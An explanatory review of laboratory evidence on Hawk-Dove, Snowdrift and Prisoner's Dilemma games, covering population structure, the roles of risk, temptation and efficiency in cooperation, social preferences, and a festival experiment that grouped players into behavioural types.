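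Neugebauer and colleagues suggest two reasons why fairness mattered so little. First, a player who answers dove with dove instead of hawk gives up a quarter of the prize, which goes to the other player. The total stays the same, because T + S equals 2R, so people who care about the total have no reason to do this. Second, fairness costs more here than in the ultimatum game. A proposer who offers half in that game can expect the other player to accept, but a player who chooses dove gives the other an incentive to play hawk and take three quarters. People may therefore find an unequal split more acceptable in Hawk-Dove.

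These students responded to hypothetical actions rather than ones they had just seen. In a small follow-up in Hannover, 11 students saw their partner's choice first, and two of the five whose partner had played hawk also played hawk. Five people are too few to estimate a rate, but people may resist more when the provocation is real.

Stronger evidence that commitment works comes from the Best Shot game, in which only the larger of two contributions to a shared good counts. It resembles a Snowdrift game in which one driver can openly refuse to shovel before the other decides. Neugebauer and colleagues report that, in earlier experiments by Glenn Harrison and Jack Hirshleifer, first movers contributed little and second movers made up for it, much as self-interested players would.

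### One population or two

A difference in role can solve the problem without a signal or a commitment, even if the role has no effect on the payoffs. Without roles, when everyone in a large population plays everyone else, people switch to hawk if the share of hawks is below V/C and to dove if it is above, so the share settles at V/C. *State-Robust Nash Predictions In Population Games* (2026) points out that the mixture stops being a best response as soon as the share moves, but in a single population this brings the share back.

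If the population is divided into two groups, such as buyers and sellers, who play only against each other, a buyer's best response depends on the share of hawks among sellers. If even slightly more than V/C of the sellers are hawks, buyers do better as doves. As buyers become doves, sellers gain more from being hawks, which gives buyers even more reason to be doves. This continues until one group is all hawks and the other all doves.

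In *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011) tested both predictions with the same people. They set V at 12 and C at 18 and added 3 to every payoff, which gives T = 15, R = 9, S = 3 and P = 0. In the mixed equilibrium, two thirds of players are hawks and the average payoff is 5. In the unequal equilibria, one group gets 15 and the other gets 3.

Seven of the eight sessions had 12 students, and one had 10. Each session ran for 20 periods of 120 seconds. The computer assigned everyone a random starting action, and the students could then switch as often as they liked while watching their payoffs change. In ten periods, each student played all the others at once, and in the other ten, only the members of the opposite group. The students knew that both arrangements existed, but no one told them which was in use, and there was no obvious clue on the screen.

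| | One population: predicted | One population: end of period | Two populations: predicted | Two populations: end of period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in hawk share between the groups | 21 points, by chance | 23 points | 100 points | 60 points |
| Total payoff, as a share of the maximum | 56% | 55% | 100% | 77% |

With one population, the share of hawks reached about two thirds within seconds and stayed there. With two populations, the share first jumped to two thirds or more, then fell about halfway to the predicted 50% as the groups separated. The total payoff was still rising when the periods ended. Without talking or knowing that they belonged to a group, people moved towards an arrangement that gave half of them a fifth of what the others got.

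In a single population, the mixture of hawk and dove arose without everyone randomising. The students mostly specialised, with some playing hawk most of the time and others dove. Only about 60% were playing the better action at any moment, but the two actions had nearly the same payoff, so the students had little reason to switch.

Oprea and colleagues suggest that the early jump in hawks may have been a kind of vendetta, in which each group tried to make the other back down. The previous period's result also mattered. The group that had been more hawkish in that period ended up more hawkish again about 90% of the time if the random starting actions favoured it, and about half the time if they clearly favoured the other group.

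### Between one population and two

Many people deal with both insiders and outsiders, like a trader who bargains with neighbours on some days and visitors on others. *Equilibrium Selection with Coupled Populations in Hawk-Dove Games* (Benndorf, Martinez-Martinez and Normann, 2016) models this with a number κ (kappa), the weight of the other group in a player's payoff. Players meet only their own group when κ is 0 and only the other group when κ is 1.

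Suppose the proportion of hawks is slightly above V/C in one group and slightly below it in the other. Members of the more hawkish group meet extra hawks within their own group, which makes being a hawk less advantageous, and extra doves in the other group, which makes it more advantageous. If κ is below 1/2, the effect of their own group is stronger and the difference between the groups shrinks. If κ is above 1/2, the difference grows.

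The two groups need not separate completely into hawks and doves. If one group is all hawks and the other all doves, a dove meets hawks with weight κ and does better by staying a dove only if κ is above V/C. With the payoffs that Oprea and colleagues used, V/C is 2/3, so for κ between 1/2 and 2/3 the model predicts one group of hawks and one mixed group.

In the experiment, 144 students in Düsseldorf played with six values of κ, for 210 seconds each. The researchers measured the separation between the two groups over the last 60 seconds. It is 0 if the groups have the same share of hawks and 1 if one is all hawks and the other all doves.

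| κ | Predicted outcome | Separation across the six sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.2 and 0.4 | both groups mix | 0 to 0.13 |
| 0.6 | one group mixes | 0.31 to 0.65 in three sessions, near 0.15 in the others |
| 0.8 | hawks against doves | 0.70 to 0.95 in five sessions, 0.45 in the other |
| 1 | hawks against doves | 0.93 on average |

The predictions were most accurate far from the thresholds. Near them, results varied considerably between sessions with the same payoffs and the same κ.

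When κ was 1, over 99% of the more hawkish group played hawk in five of the six sessions, but in several sessions almost a fifth of the other group did too. Benndorf and colleagues think that some members of the losing group gave up payoffs to try to reverse the roles. When κ was 0.8, the groups sometimes switched roles several times within a period, so such attempts had some chance of success.

### Why buyers and sellers may keep mixing

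Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber observe that buyers and sellers of houses seem to divide the gain fairly evenly in most sales and to fail often in their negotiations, as they would if both groups contained hawks and doves. If one group were all hawks and the other all doves, every sale would go through and most of the gain would go to the hawks, whether they were buyers or sellers.

They attribute this to people knowing little about how others behave. In one version of their model, newcomers observe the actions of a few members of the other group, choose the best response to that sample, and keep playing it. Hawk is the best response if the share of hawks in the sample is below V/C.

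Suppose V/C is 0.2, nearly all buyers are hawks and nearly all sellers are doves. A new buyer who samples four sellers and sees one hawk estimates the share of hawks at 25% and becomes a dove. A new seller who sees one of the few dovish buyers becomes a hawk only if that buyer is the whole sample. A larger sample is more likely to contain an exception of either kind, but the exception has less influence on the estimate. If enough people have small samples and enough have large ones, the exceptions multiply and the split between hawkish buyers and dovish sellers breaks down. V/C must also not be too close to one half.

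The resulting mixture can be uneven, with nearly all of one group playing hawk and nearly all of the other playing dove. In another version, newcomers compare the payoffs from a few trials of each action. Arigapudi and colleagues find that this version more readily supports a mixture in which both groups behave alike. Arigapudi and Heller (2025) develop it further in *Stable mixing in Hawk–Dove Games under best experienced payoff dynamics* and find that learning from a few trials often prevents the groups from separating.

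The model is compatible with the two laboratory experiments, because both showed players the average behaviour and payoffs of the whole opposing group. Arigapudi and colleagues propose a test in which players see only what their own opponent does. They predict that two groups would then keep mixing Hawk and Dove under some payoffs, especially when V/C is not far below 1. Until someone runs that test, the experiments are better evidence about markets with public information than about private bargaining.

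### Snowdrift against the Prisoner's Dilemma

*Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* describes Snowdrift as a weaker dilemma than the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting is not dominant. Kümmerli, Colliard and colleagues (2007), in *Human cooperation in social dilemmas*, compared how people play the two games. They assigned 96 students in Lausanne to 48 pairs, and half the pairs played each game. Each pair played 12 rounds without knowing when the game would end.

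| | T | R | S | P | Temptation | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 400 | 300 | −100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Snowdrift | 300 | 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | −100 |

Temptation is the same in both games, but risk is 100 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and −100 in Snowdrift. Students cooperated in 48% of their choices in Snowdrift and 29% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though mutual cooperation earned them only 200 more than mutual defection in Snowdrift, compared with 300 more in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The difference in risk probably explains this, because it makes cooperating the best response to a defector in Snowdrift.

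The rate in Snowdrift was close to the 50% of the mixed equilibrium, but this doesn't show that the students were playing that equilibrium. They kept the same partner, so they could retaliate or take turns, and many patterns of play could average near 50%. The payment scheme was also unusual, with payoffs in Monopoly money and real money only for the four highest scorers in each game.

The results also contradict Simpson's proposal that men defect out of greed and women out of fear. By that account, men should defect more than women in Snowdrift, which has temptation but no risk, while the Prisoner's Dilemma gives both sexes a reason to defect. Kümmerli and colleagues instead found that men and women cooperated about equally in Snowdrift, but that pairs of women cooperated more than twice as often as pairs of men in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Only five pairs of women played the Prisoner's Dilemma,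 however, so the size of that difference is uncertain.

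## Prisoner's Dilemma: temptation and risk together

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, temptation and risk are both positive. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but each gets less if both defect than if both cooperate.

### Where the game came from

In January 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that studied military strategy, had two colleagues play the same game a hundred times in a row. Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, gives the payoffs, which were in pennies:

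| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 0.5, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Row defects** | 1, −1 | 0, 0.5 |

The two players had different payoffs, but defecting was dominant for both. If both had always defected, Row would have earned nothing and Column 50 cents. If both had always cooperated, Row would have earned 50 cents and Column a dollar. Row actually earned 40 cents and Column 65. Flood and Dresher took this as evidence against the theory that people play Nash equilibria.

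John Nash, who had commented on a draft, disagreed. A hundred rounds with one partner are one long game in which each player can react to the other. Nash expected very different results if players changed partners and learned nothing about anyone's choices until the end.

The mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the story about prisoners to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford. Rasmusen (2005) dates Tucker's handout, titled "A Two-Person Dilemma", to May 1950. In the story, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and invites each to confess. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole, and if neither does, both get a token sentence on a lesser charge. A suspect cooperates with the other by staying silent and defects by confessing. The name "prisoner's dilemma" first appeared in print in 1957,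 in a book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

### The argument for defecting

In the example table, Row gets 12 instead of 10 by defecting if Column cooperates, and 5 instead of 3 if Column defects. Row therefore gains 2 by defecting, whatever Column does. Column can reason in the same way, so both defect and get 5 each, when they could have had 10 each by cooperating.

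The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, for the argument to work, each player needs to know only their own payoffs and doesn't have to predict the other's choice or believe that the other is rational.

If the players do know each other's payoffs, one tempted player is enough to cause mutual defection. Suppose Row has the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma table and Column has those of the Stag Hunt table, where T is 8. Column would rather cooperate if Row did. But Column can work out that Row will defect, so Column defects too and gets 5 instead of 3.

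People often object to the dominance argument by asking what would happen if everybody followed it. Two people who both followed it would do worse than two who both followed a rule of cooperating. Binmore (2015), in *Why all the fuss?*, finds versions of this objection in Kant and Spinoza and rejects them because one person's choice doesn't determine what everybody does.

The objection would work if cooperating made the other player more likely to cooperate. In the example table, each percentage point added to the other's chance of cooperating raises a player's expected payoff by 0.07. Cooperating gives up 2, so it would have to raise that chance by more than 2/7, or about 29 percentage points, to leave the player better off. Players who choose separately and in secret can't influence each other this way.

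### Why trust is not enough

Mutual trust removes the reason to defect in a Stag Hunt but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma. As a player's confidence that the other will cooperate rises from 0% to 100%, the expected payoff from cooperating rises from 3 to 10, and the expected payoff from defecting rises from 5 to 12. Defecting yields 2 more whatever the player's confidence.

Promises to cooperate have the same weakness. In the Stag Hunt, a player who believes the other's promise does best by keeping their own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, such a player gets 12 by breaking their promise and 10 by keeping it. Even a player who plans to defect has reason to promise cooperation, because their payoff rises by 7 if the promise persuades the other to cooperate.

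Two self-interested players therefore need something besides trust, such as an enforceable contract, a penalty for defecting or the prospect of meeting again.

### Three ways to measure the incentives

If people cared only about their own payoffs, everyone would defect in a one-shot game, which partners play only once. In experiments, many people cooperate even when they are anonymous and will never meet their partner again, and how many do so varies with the payoffs. Researchers have tried to find out which payoff differences matter, often using three indices:

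- RISK = (P − S) / P, the share of the mutual-defection payoff that a player loses by cooperating with a defector
- TEMPT = (T − R) / T, the share of the temptation payoff that a player gives up by cooperating with a cooperator
- EFF = (R − P) / R, the share of the mutual-cooperation payoff that players lose if both defect

In the example table, RISK is 0.4, TEMPT is 0.17 and EFF (efficiency) is 0.5. Multiplying all payoffs by the same number leaves the indices unchanged, but adding a constant changes them. If each player also received a show-up fee of 10, and the experimenter counted it in the payoffs, RISK would fall to 0.13, TEMPT to 0.09 and EFF to 0.25, although the differences between payoffs would stay the same.

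The incentives are hard to study separately because R and P each affect two of them. Raising R reduces temptation and makes mutual cooperation better relative to mutual defection. Gächter and colleagues point out that this complicates a 2016 experiment by Gary Charness and others, in which cooperation rose with R. In another 2016 experiment, by Christoph Engel and Lilia Zhurakhovska, cooperation fell as P rose, but a higher P both increases risk and makes mutual defection less bad.

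*Cooperation in PD Games* (Ahn, Ostrom and colleagues, 2001) avoided this problem by keeping R and P constant across four games that combined high and low values of T and S. Both greed and fear helped predict who cooperated, and Gächter and colleagues report that greed had the larger effect.

The participants in that experiment had earlier played coordination games, in which they could do well by matching each other's choices. Those who had reached the best equilibrium cooperated more in the Prisoner's Dilemma, especially if they had kept the same partner. Participants also learned the result of each game before playing the next. Their choices therefore reflected their experience with other people as well as the payoffs.

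### The case for risk

*Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018) analysed 96 earlier studies with more than 3,500 participants and reached a different conclusion. RISK best explained the differences in cooperation between one-shot games, while TEMPT best explained them in games with a fixed number of rounds. Men and women cooperated equally often on average, but women cooperated more than men when risk was low and less when it was high. This fits Simpson's proposal that fear matters more to women.

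In a London School of Economics blog post, Mengel concluded that people often fail to cooperate because they worry about being exploited, and usually not because of greed. The post's example is the British game show *Golden Balls*, in which two finalists each choose to split or steal a jackpot. If both split, they get half each. If only one steals, that contestant gets everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Splitting carries no risk in the sense used here, because a contestant whose partner steals gets nothing either way. Contestants cooperated surprisingly often, even though stealing from a partner who splits doubles one's winnings.

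The show is imperfect evidence about the Prisoner's Dilemma. P equals S, which puts the game on the border with Hawk-Dove, and the RISK index can't be calculated because P is zero. Contestants may also care how they look to the television audience.

Gächter and colleagues found a similar problem in Mengel's data. The finding about one-shot games rests on 73 games in which people either played once or changed partners at random, but some of these had P equal to S, and two had the payoff order of Hawk-Dove. Gächter and colleagues repeated the analysis with stricter definitions. The table shows the average change in cooperation, in percentage points, when one index rose by 0.1 and the other two stayed the same.

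| Games included | Number | RISK | TEMPT | EFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 73 | −2.6 | 0.0 | +2.9 |
| T > R > P > S | 66 | −1.4 | +0.5 | +3.6 |
| T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S | 36 | −0.5 | −4.9 | +3.0 |
| T > R > P > S but 2R ≤ T + S | 30 | −1.8 | −1.7 | +4.4 |

In the 36 games that meet both standard conditions, the effect of RISK is close to zero. Gächter and colleagues suggest that RISK may matter more when a cooperator and a defector together earn more than two cooperators. In those games, a lower RISK means a higher S, which makes this high-total outcome more attractive.

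However, 36 games are too few to rule out an effect of RISK. The margin of error on the −0.5 is about ±2.5 points, so the data are also compatible with the −2.6 that Mengel found. The estimates for the 36 and the 30 games also don't differ significantly. The reanalysis does show that Mengel's result depends partly on games that many researchers wouldn't count as Prisoner's Dilemmas.

### Eight games that vary one incentive at a time

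In a preliminary experiment by Gächter and colleagues, with 62 people and 15 games, cooperation ranged from 37% to 77%. It rose by about 4 percentage points for each increase of 0.1 in EFF, while RISK and TEMPT had no clear effect. But the three indices often changed together, so the researchers designed eight new games that combined high and low values of each index. R was always 500.

Students at the University of Nottingham and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, played all eight games. They had to answer eight questions about the payoffs before each choice, and they didn't learn the results until the end, when the computer picked one game for payment. In a second study, 1,609 Mechanical Turk workers each played one of the eight games. The last three columns give the percentage who cooperated.

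| T | P | S | RISK | TEMPT | EFF | Students, all games | Workers, all games | Workers, one game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 200 | 90 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 49 | 59 | 61 |
| 600 | 200 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 45 | 60 | 64 |
| 800 | 200 | 90 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 36 | 47 | 59 |
| 800 | 200 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 38 | 40 | 53 |
| 600 | 400 | 180 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 38 | 50 | 47 |
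| 600 | 400 | 40 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 33 | 48 | 50 |
| 800 | 400 | 180 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 28 | 45 | 56 |
| 800 | 400 | 40 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 28 | 42 | 53 |

Cooperation ranged from 28% to 49% among students and from 40% to 60% among workers who played every game. A quarter of the students and 17% of these workers always defected, while 8% of the students and 13% of these workers always cooperated. The rest changed their choice from game to game.

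Averaging over the other two indices gives the percentage-point change in cooperation when each index rises from its low to its high value.

| | Students, all games | Workers, all games | Workers, one game |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISK | −2 | −3 | −1 |
| TEMPT | −9 | −11 | 0 |
| EFF | +10 | +5 | +8 |

RISK had no significant effect in any group. TEMPT mattered to people who played all eight games, but not to those who played only one. Only EFF mattered in all three groups.

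Among people who played one game, the benefit of mutual cooperation seems to have influenced choices mainly when temptation was low. When T was 600, cooperation was 14 points higher in the games with high EFF, but when T was 800, it was 3 points higher in one comparison and no higher in the other. Raising TEMPT reduced cooperation by about 6 points when EFF was high and increased it by 6 when EFF was low, so these changes cancelled out in the average. Each of these comparisons is less certain than the overall result, because only about 200 people played each game.

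### Why the studies disagree

Researchers' advice has changed with the evidence. Mengel recommended reducing the risk of cooperating. Gaechter, Lee and Sefton (2020), in *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in Prisoner's Dilemmas*, found that temptation had the largest effect and recommended curbing it. Their 2024 paper with Till Weber added the study in which each person played one game, and recommended increasing the benefit of mutual cooperation instead.

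Gächter and colleagues suggest that playing several games draws attention to temptation. Someone who has just seen a T of 600 will notice a T of 800, while someone who sees only one game has nothing to compare it with. People who play several games may also think the experimenter wants them to respond to the changes. The two groups of workers came from the same website and played the same games, and their responses to TEMPT differed by too much to be chance, so the design probably mattered. But comparison between games doesn't explain why EFF still affected people who saw only one.

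People who played one game may also have paid less attention to the payoffs. The two actions were labelled A and B, and the computer randomly chose which one meant cooperating. Most of these participants expected their partner to choose A, whatever the payoffs were.

The choice of percentages affects the results too. When P rises from 200 to 400 in these games, S also doubles, which keeps RISK constant. But the amount a player loses by cooperating with a defector, P − S, doubles as well, from 110 to 220 or from 180 to 360. Games with low EFF therefore also have more risk in the sense used in the rest of this comparison. The added risk probably explains little of EFF's effect, because raising P − S from 220 to 360 while P stayed at 400 hardly changed cooperation.

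The experiment also varied temptation more than risk. T − R rose by 200 from the low to the high value of TEMPT, while P − S rose by only 70 or 140 from the low to the high value of RISK. Among people who played all eight games, temptation had four or five times the effect of risk per step from low to high, but only two to three times the effect per point of payoff. Even the lower value of RISK, 0.55, was fairly high, so the experiment didn't test what happens when cooperating is nearly safe, as on the game show.

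Mengel's data cover a wider range of games, but they come from studies that also differed in their instructions, participants and procedures. If experimenters who chose riskier payoffs also tended to run their studies differently in other ways, the effects of those differences could be mistaken for an effect of RISK. The controlled experiments are better evidence of what causes cooperation, and they support EFF most consistently. They don't establish how much risk matters when it is low, or how much temptation matters to someone making a single decision.

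### What players expect of each other

People who expected their partner to cooperate were much more likely to cooperate themselves. Among the students, cooperation was about 6 points higher for every 10-point increase in the expected chance that the partner would cooperate, and the results for workers were similar.

Self-interest can't explain this. In the game with T = 800, P = 200 and S = 90, defecting earns 110 more than cooperating if the other player defects and 300 more if the other player cooperates, so a self-interested player would have more reason to defect as trust increased.

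Many people seem to be conditional cooperators, willing to cooperate if they think the other player will. Alternatively, people may decide what to do and then assume that others will do the same. Gächter and colleagues favour the first explanation, because in experiments on related games, changing people's expectations changed how much they cooperated.

Students also expected less cooperation when TEMPT was high and more when EFF was high. The researchers estimated that these changes in expectations accounted for 21% of TEMPT's effect on the students' choices and 37% of EFF's effect. These estimates rest on the strong assumption that nothing else influenced both expectations and choices.

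Conditional cooperation may also explain why RISK had so little effect. Risk matters to players who expect the other player to defect, but Gächter and colleagues note that most such players want to defect anyway. Players who expect cooperation have less reason to think about S.

### How a dislike of being ahead changes the game

Trust can matter in the Prisoner's Dilemma if players care about more than their own payoffs. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, β stands for a dislike of being ahead and α for a dislike of being behind. A player who defects on a cooperator in the example table gets 12 and finishes 9 ahead, for a utility of 12 − 9β. This is less than the 10 from mutual cooperation if

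β > 2/9

Such a player prefers to cooperate with a cooperator. The best response to a defector is still to defect, because cooperating gives a utility of 3 − 9α, which is below the 5 from defecting. If both players have a β above 2/9, the game becomes a Stag Hunt. In general, the change requires β to be above (T − R)/(T − S), the index of normalised greed.

These players need a lot of trust to cooperate, because they dislike being behind, which makes cooperating with a defector worse for them. If α and β are both 1/2, the utilities are 10 for R, 7.5 for T, 5 for P and −1.5 for S, and a player should cooperate only if the other is at least 72% likely to do so. Under Fehr and Schmidt's limits on α and β, the break-even probability in the example table is always above 61%. A dislike of unequal payoffs can therefore explain cooperation only among people who think their partners are fairly likely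 to cooperate.

Both players must also have such preferences. If Row has a β above 2/9 and Column cares only about money, Column will defect, and Row's best response is to defect too. If Row doesn't know Column's preferences, Row has to judge how likely Column is to be fair-minded and also to trust Row.

### How concern for the other player changes the game

Some people may value the other player's payoff for its own sake. Suppose a player's utility is their own payoff plus w times the other's. In the example table, cooperating instead of defecting costs the player 2 and gives the other player 7, whatever the other does. The player therefore does better to cooperate if 7w is more than 2, or

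w > 2/7

Cooperating is then dominant, and if both players have a weight above 2/7, the game becomes Harmony. Unlike a player who dislikes being ahead, such a player cooperates even when the other is certain to defect, and so doesn't need to trust them.

The threshold is the same against a cooperator and a defector only because temptation and risk are equal in this table. In general, a player cooperates with a cooperator if w is above (T − R)/(R − S), and with a defector if w is above (P − S)/(T − P). The same concern for others can therefore have different effects in different Prisoner's Dilemmas. The table below uses w = 0.4 for four of the eight games from the experiment, all with R = 500.

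| T | P | S | Weight needed to cooperate with a cooperator | Weight needed to cooperate with a defector | The game when w = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 200 | 90 | 0.24 | 0.28 | Harmony |
| 800 | 200 | 20 | 0.63 | 0.30 | Hawk-Dove |
| 600 | 400 | 40 | 0.22 | 1.80 | Stag Hunt |
| 800 | 400 | 180 | 0.94 | 0.55 | Prisoner's Dilemma |

All three groups of participants cooperated more in the first of these games than in the other three.

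Concern for others can also explain why the benefit of mutual cooperation matters, even though R − P doesn't appear in the formula for the gain from defecting. Suppose P falls from 5 to 2 and S from 3 to 0 in the example table. Temptation and risk are still 2, so a self-interested player has the same reason to defect. But cooperating now raises the other player's payoff by 10 instead of 7, so the weight needed to cooperate falls from 2/7 to 1/5. The threshold for β also falls, from 2/9 to 1/6, because a player who defects on a cooperator finishes further ahead.

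Economists call the pleasure of doing the right thing warm glow. If it always added 3 to a player's payoff from cooperating, the player would cooperate in both versions of the table. A warm glow of fixed size therefore can't explain the effect of EFF, but one that grows with the good a player does could.

Gächter and colleagues discuss several other motives. In team reasoning, players ask what they should do together, and the answer is to cooperate. In guilt aversion, a player cooperates to avoid disappointing a partner who they think expects it. The experiments were not designed to tell these motives apart, and all of them could become stronger as mutual cooperation becomes more valuable.

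### Is it still a Prisoner's Dilemma?

Some theorists would object that a person who prefers to cooperate is not playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. On this view, payoffs represent everything a player cares about, including fairness and the other player's welfare. If someone prefers mutual cooperation to defecting on a cooperator, then R is greater than T for that person, and the payoffs define a different game.

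The view is strongest in the theory of revealed preference, in which a payoff only describes what a person would choose. *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much* (Northcott and Alexandrova, 2015) reports that Binmore holds this view. It helps explain why he calls the standard analysis trivial. If T > R and P > S mean that a player would choose to defect in each case, it follows almost by definition that the player will defect.

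The objection is right about the dominance argument. An experiment in which people cooperate when playing for money doesn't refute the argument, because it concerns what players value, and the experimenter controls only what they are paid. Gächter and colleagues accept this distinction and say that their payoffs are amounts of money and that they make no claim about how much people value them.

But if payoffs include every motive, the theory can't predict what people will do in a new situation until someone finds out what they value. Northcott and Alexandrova similarly complain that utility maximisation is defined so thinly that almost any behaviour could count as an example. Saying that people cooperated because they preferred to cooperate explains nothing. A value of β or w is informative only if researchers measure it in one task and use it to predict choices in another.

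The objection also doesn't limit the dilemma to selfish people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that players can have any goals. Two fundraisers might each care only about their own charity and keep none of the money. If each could raise more by running down the other's cause, but both would raise less if they both did it, they would face a Prisoner's Dilemma without either being selfish. The conflict disappears if the players care enough about each other's goals, or about how their results compare.

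## How the same people choose across the games

Most of the experiments described so far used one type of game, so they can't show whether people who cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma also hunt stag or play dove. In Barcelona, Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues had the same people play all four types.

### An experiment at a games festival

Over two days in December 2014, the researchers recruited 541 visitors at a games festival. Their average age was 31, and almost two thirds were male. The published dataset lists 45 sessions, typically with 10 to 25 people each. Everyone played on a tablet for 13 to 18 rounds, without knowing the number in advance. In each round, the computer gave each player a new anonymous partner and picked one of the 121 payoff tables at random. R was 10 and P was 5 in every table.

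Two randomly chosen colours stood for the actions, so nobody saw the words "cooperate" and "defect". Players had 40 seconds to choose, and the screen then showed them what both players had chosen and earned. The researchers collected 8,366 decisions, about 69 for each table and 15 for each person.

Players got one ticket for every 40 points, in a lottery for four shopping coupons worth 50 euros each. The most common number of tickets was two. If everyone had two, each ticket would be worth about 18 cents on average, and an extra 2 points in one round would be worth less than a cent. Players who tried to score well were therefore probably motivated mostly by the points themselves.

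### Cooperation in the four games

The table shows how often people cooperated, alongside the average cooperation rate across the symmetric Nash equilibria, in which both players follow the same rule. The margin of error for each observed rate is about 2 percentage points.

| Game | Observed cooperation | Equilibrium average |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 29% | 0% |
| Hawk-Dove | 40% | 50% |
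| Stag Hunt | 46% | 50% |
| Harmony | 80% | 100% |

Across the whole plane, people cooperated 49% of the time, very close to the theoretical average of 50%. This match is weak evidence for the theory, because higher cooperation than predicted in the Prisoner's Dilemma offset lower cooperation than predicted in the other games.

The two middle rows are also a weak test. Across the 25 Hawk-Dove tables, the mixed equilibrium averages 50% cooperation but ranges from 17% to 83% depending on the payoffs. In a Stag Hunt, everyone hunting stag and everyone hunting hare are both equilibria, so 50% is not a prediction for any particular table.

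The theory is more definite for the Prisoner's Dilemma and Harmony because each has a dominant action. About half the participants chose that action nearly every time in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and about half did in Harmony, but only about 30% did in both. Cooperation fell slightly over the rounds in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Hawk-Dove, rose slightly in Harmony and had no clear trend in the Stag Hunt.

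### Five groups of players

The researchers described each person with four numbers, the share of choices in which that person cooperated in each type of game. They then used k-means clustering to group people with similar numbers. This method requires choosing the number of groups in advance, so the researchers tried every number from 2 to 20. Five gave the best balance between similarity within groups and distance between them.

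The algorithm formed the groups without a preset description of what they should look like. The researchers then looked at each group's choices across the plane, found a simple rule that described them, and named the group. The last four columns below show each rule applied to this report's example tables.

| Group | Share | Rule | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt | Hawk-Dove | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
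| Envious | 30% | cooperate if S is at least T | defect | defect | defect | defect |
| Pessimist | 21% | cooperate if S is above P | defect | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| Optimist | 20% | cooperate if R is above T | defect | cooperate | defect | cooperate |
| Trustful | 17% | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| Undefined | 12% | no clear rule | about 50:50 | about 50:50 | about 50:50 | about 50:50 |

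The Envious rule leads to defection even in the example Harmony table, where S is 7 and T is 8. This is one of six Harmony tables in the experiment, out of 25, where the rule leads to defection. In the other 19, it leads to cooperation.

These rules predict cooperation rates close to those observed. If everyone had followed their group's rule perfectly, and the Undefined players had tossed a coin, people would have cooperated 23% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 43% in the Stag Hunt, 44% in Hawk-Dove and 87% in Harmony. The observed rates in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Harmony were closer to 50% than predicted, as expected if people sometimes broke their rule or made mistakes.

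The groups are unlikely to be an accident of the method. When the researchers shuffled the choices among players, no number of groups stood out. Five was still the best number when they left out 300 randomly chosen people, more than half the sample. Age and sex did not differ significantly between the groups.

The group a given person belongs to is less certain, because a typical player made only about three choices in each type of game. Someone who tossed a coin for three choices in each of the four types would have a one in four chance of fitting one of the four named patterns, judged by their more frequent choice in each type. Some people in the named groups may therefore have had no rule.

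### Why average cooperation follows S − T

Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues noticed that they could predict average cooperation from S − T without knowing the type of game. Cooperation was low when S was far below T, rose as the gap narrowed and was high when S was above T. S − T is −9 in the example Prisoner's Dilemma, −5 in both the Stag Hunt and Hawk-Dove, and −1 in Harmony.

By this measure, the Stag Hunt and Hawk-Dove look alike, even though a self-interested player should match the other's action in the Stag Hunt and do the opposite in Hawk-Dove. S − T also averages −5 over the experiment's 25 tables of each type. The observed rates of 46% and 40% are close but differ by more than the margin of error, so people did distinguish a little between the two games.

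The researchers' explanation is that people compete. A defector finishes T − S ahead of a cooperator, so people who want to come out ahead, or fear falling behind, have more reason to defect when that gap is large.

But T − S is also the sum of temptation, risk and R − P, and R − P was always 5. The same pattern would therefore appear if people responded to temptation plus risk and did not care who finished ahead. Rapoport's K-index also implies this pattern, because K was always 5/(T − S) in this experiment, and the researchers credit Rapoport with pointing it out earlier.

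A self-interested player with no idea what the other will do has good reason to respond to that sum. Against someone equally likely to cooperate or defect, cooperating rather than defecting gains on average

(R + S − T − P) / 2 = (5 + S − T) / 2

This player should cooperate if S − T is above −5 and defect if it is below. In the example Stag Hunt and Hawk-Dove tables, S − T is exactly −5, so the player does equally well either way.

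Averaging over different kinds of people could also produce the S − T pattern. Optimists cooperate in Stag Hunt and defect in Hawk-Dove, while Pessimists do the reverse. Because the two groups are almost the same size, their combined cooperation rate is about the same in both games. The average therefore looks as if people can't tell the games apart, even though 41% of the participants belonged to groups that treat them in opposite ways. In the researchers' simulations, a population that followed the group rules in the observed proportions reproduced the pattern.

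### Choices do not reveal motives

The groups are named for their patterns of choices, and the experiment did not measure the reasons for those choices. Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues say that Optimists aim for the largest payoff, that Pessimists guard against the smallest, and that neither rule is rational. But a self-interested player who was sure that the other would cooperate would compare only R and T, and would choose as an Optimist does. One who was sure that the other would defect would compare only S and P, and would choose as a Pessimist does. The two groups may therefore differ in what they expect of others rather than in how they decide. Asking players what they expected would have helped to separate these explanations.

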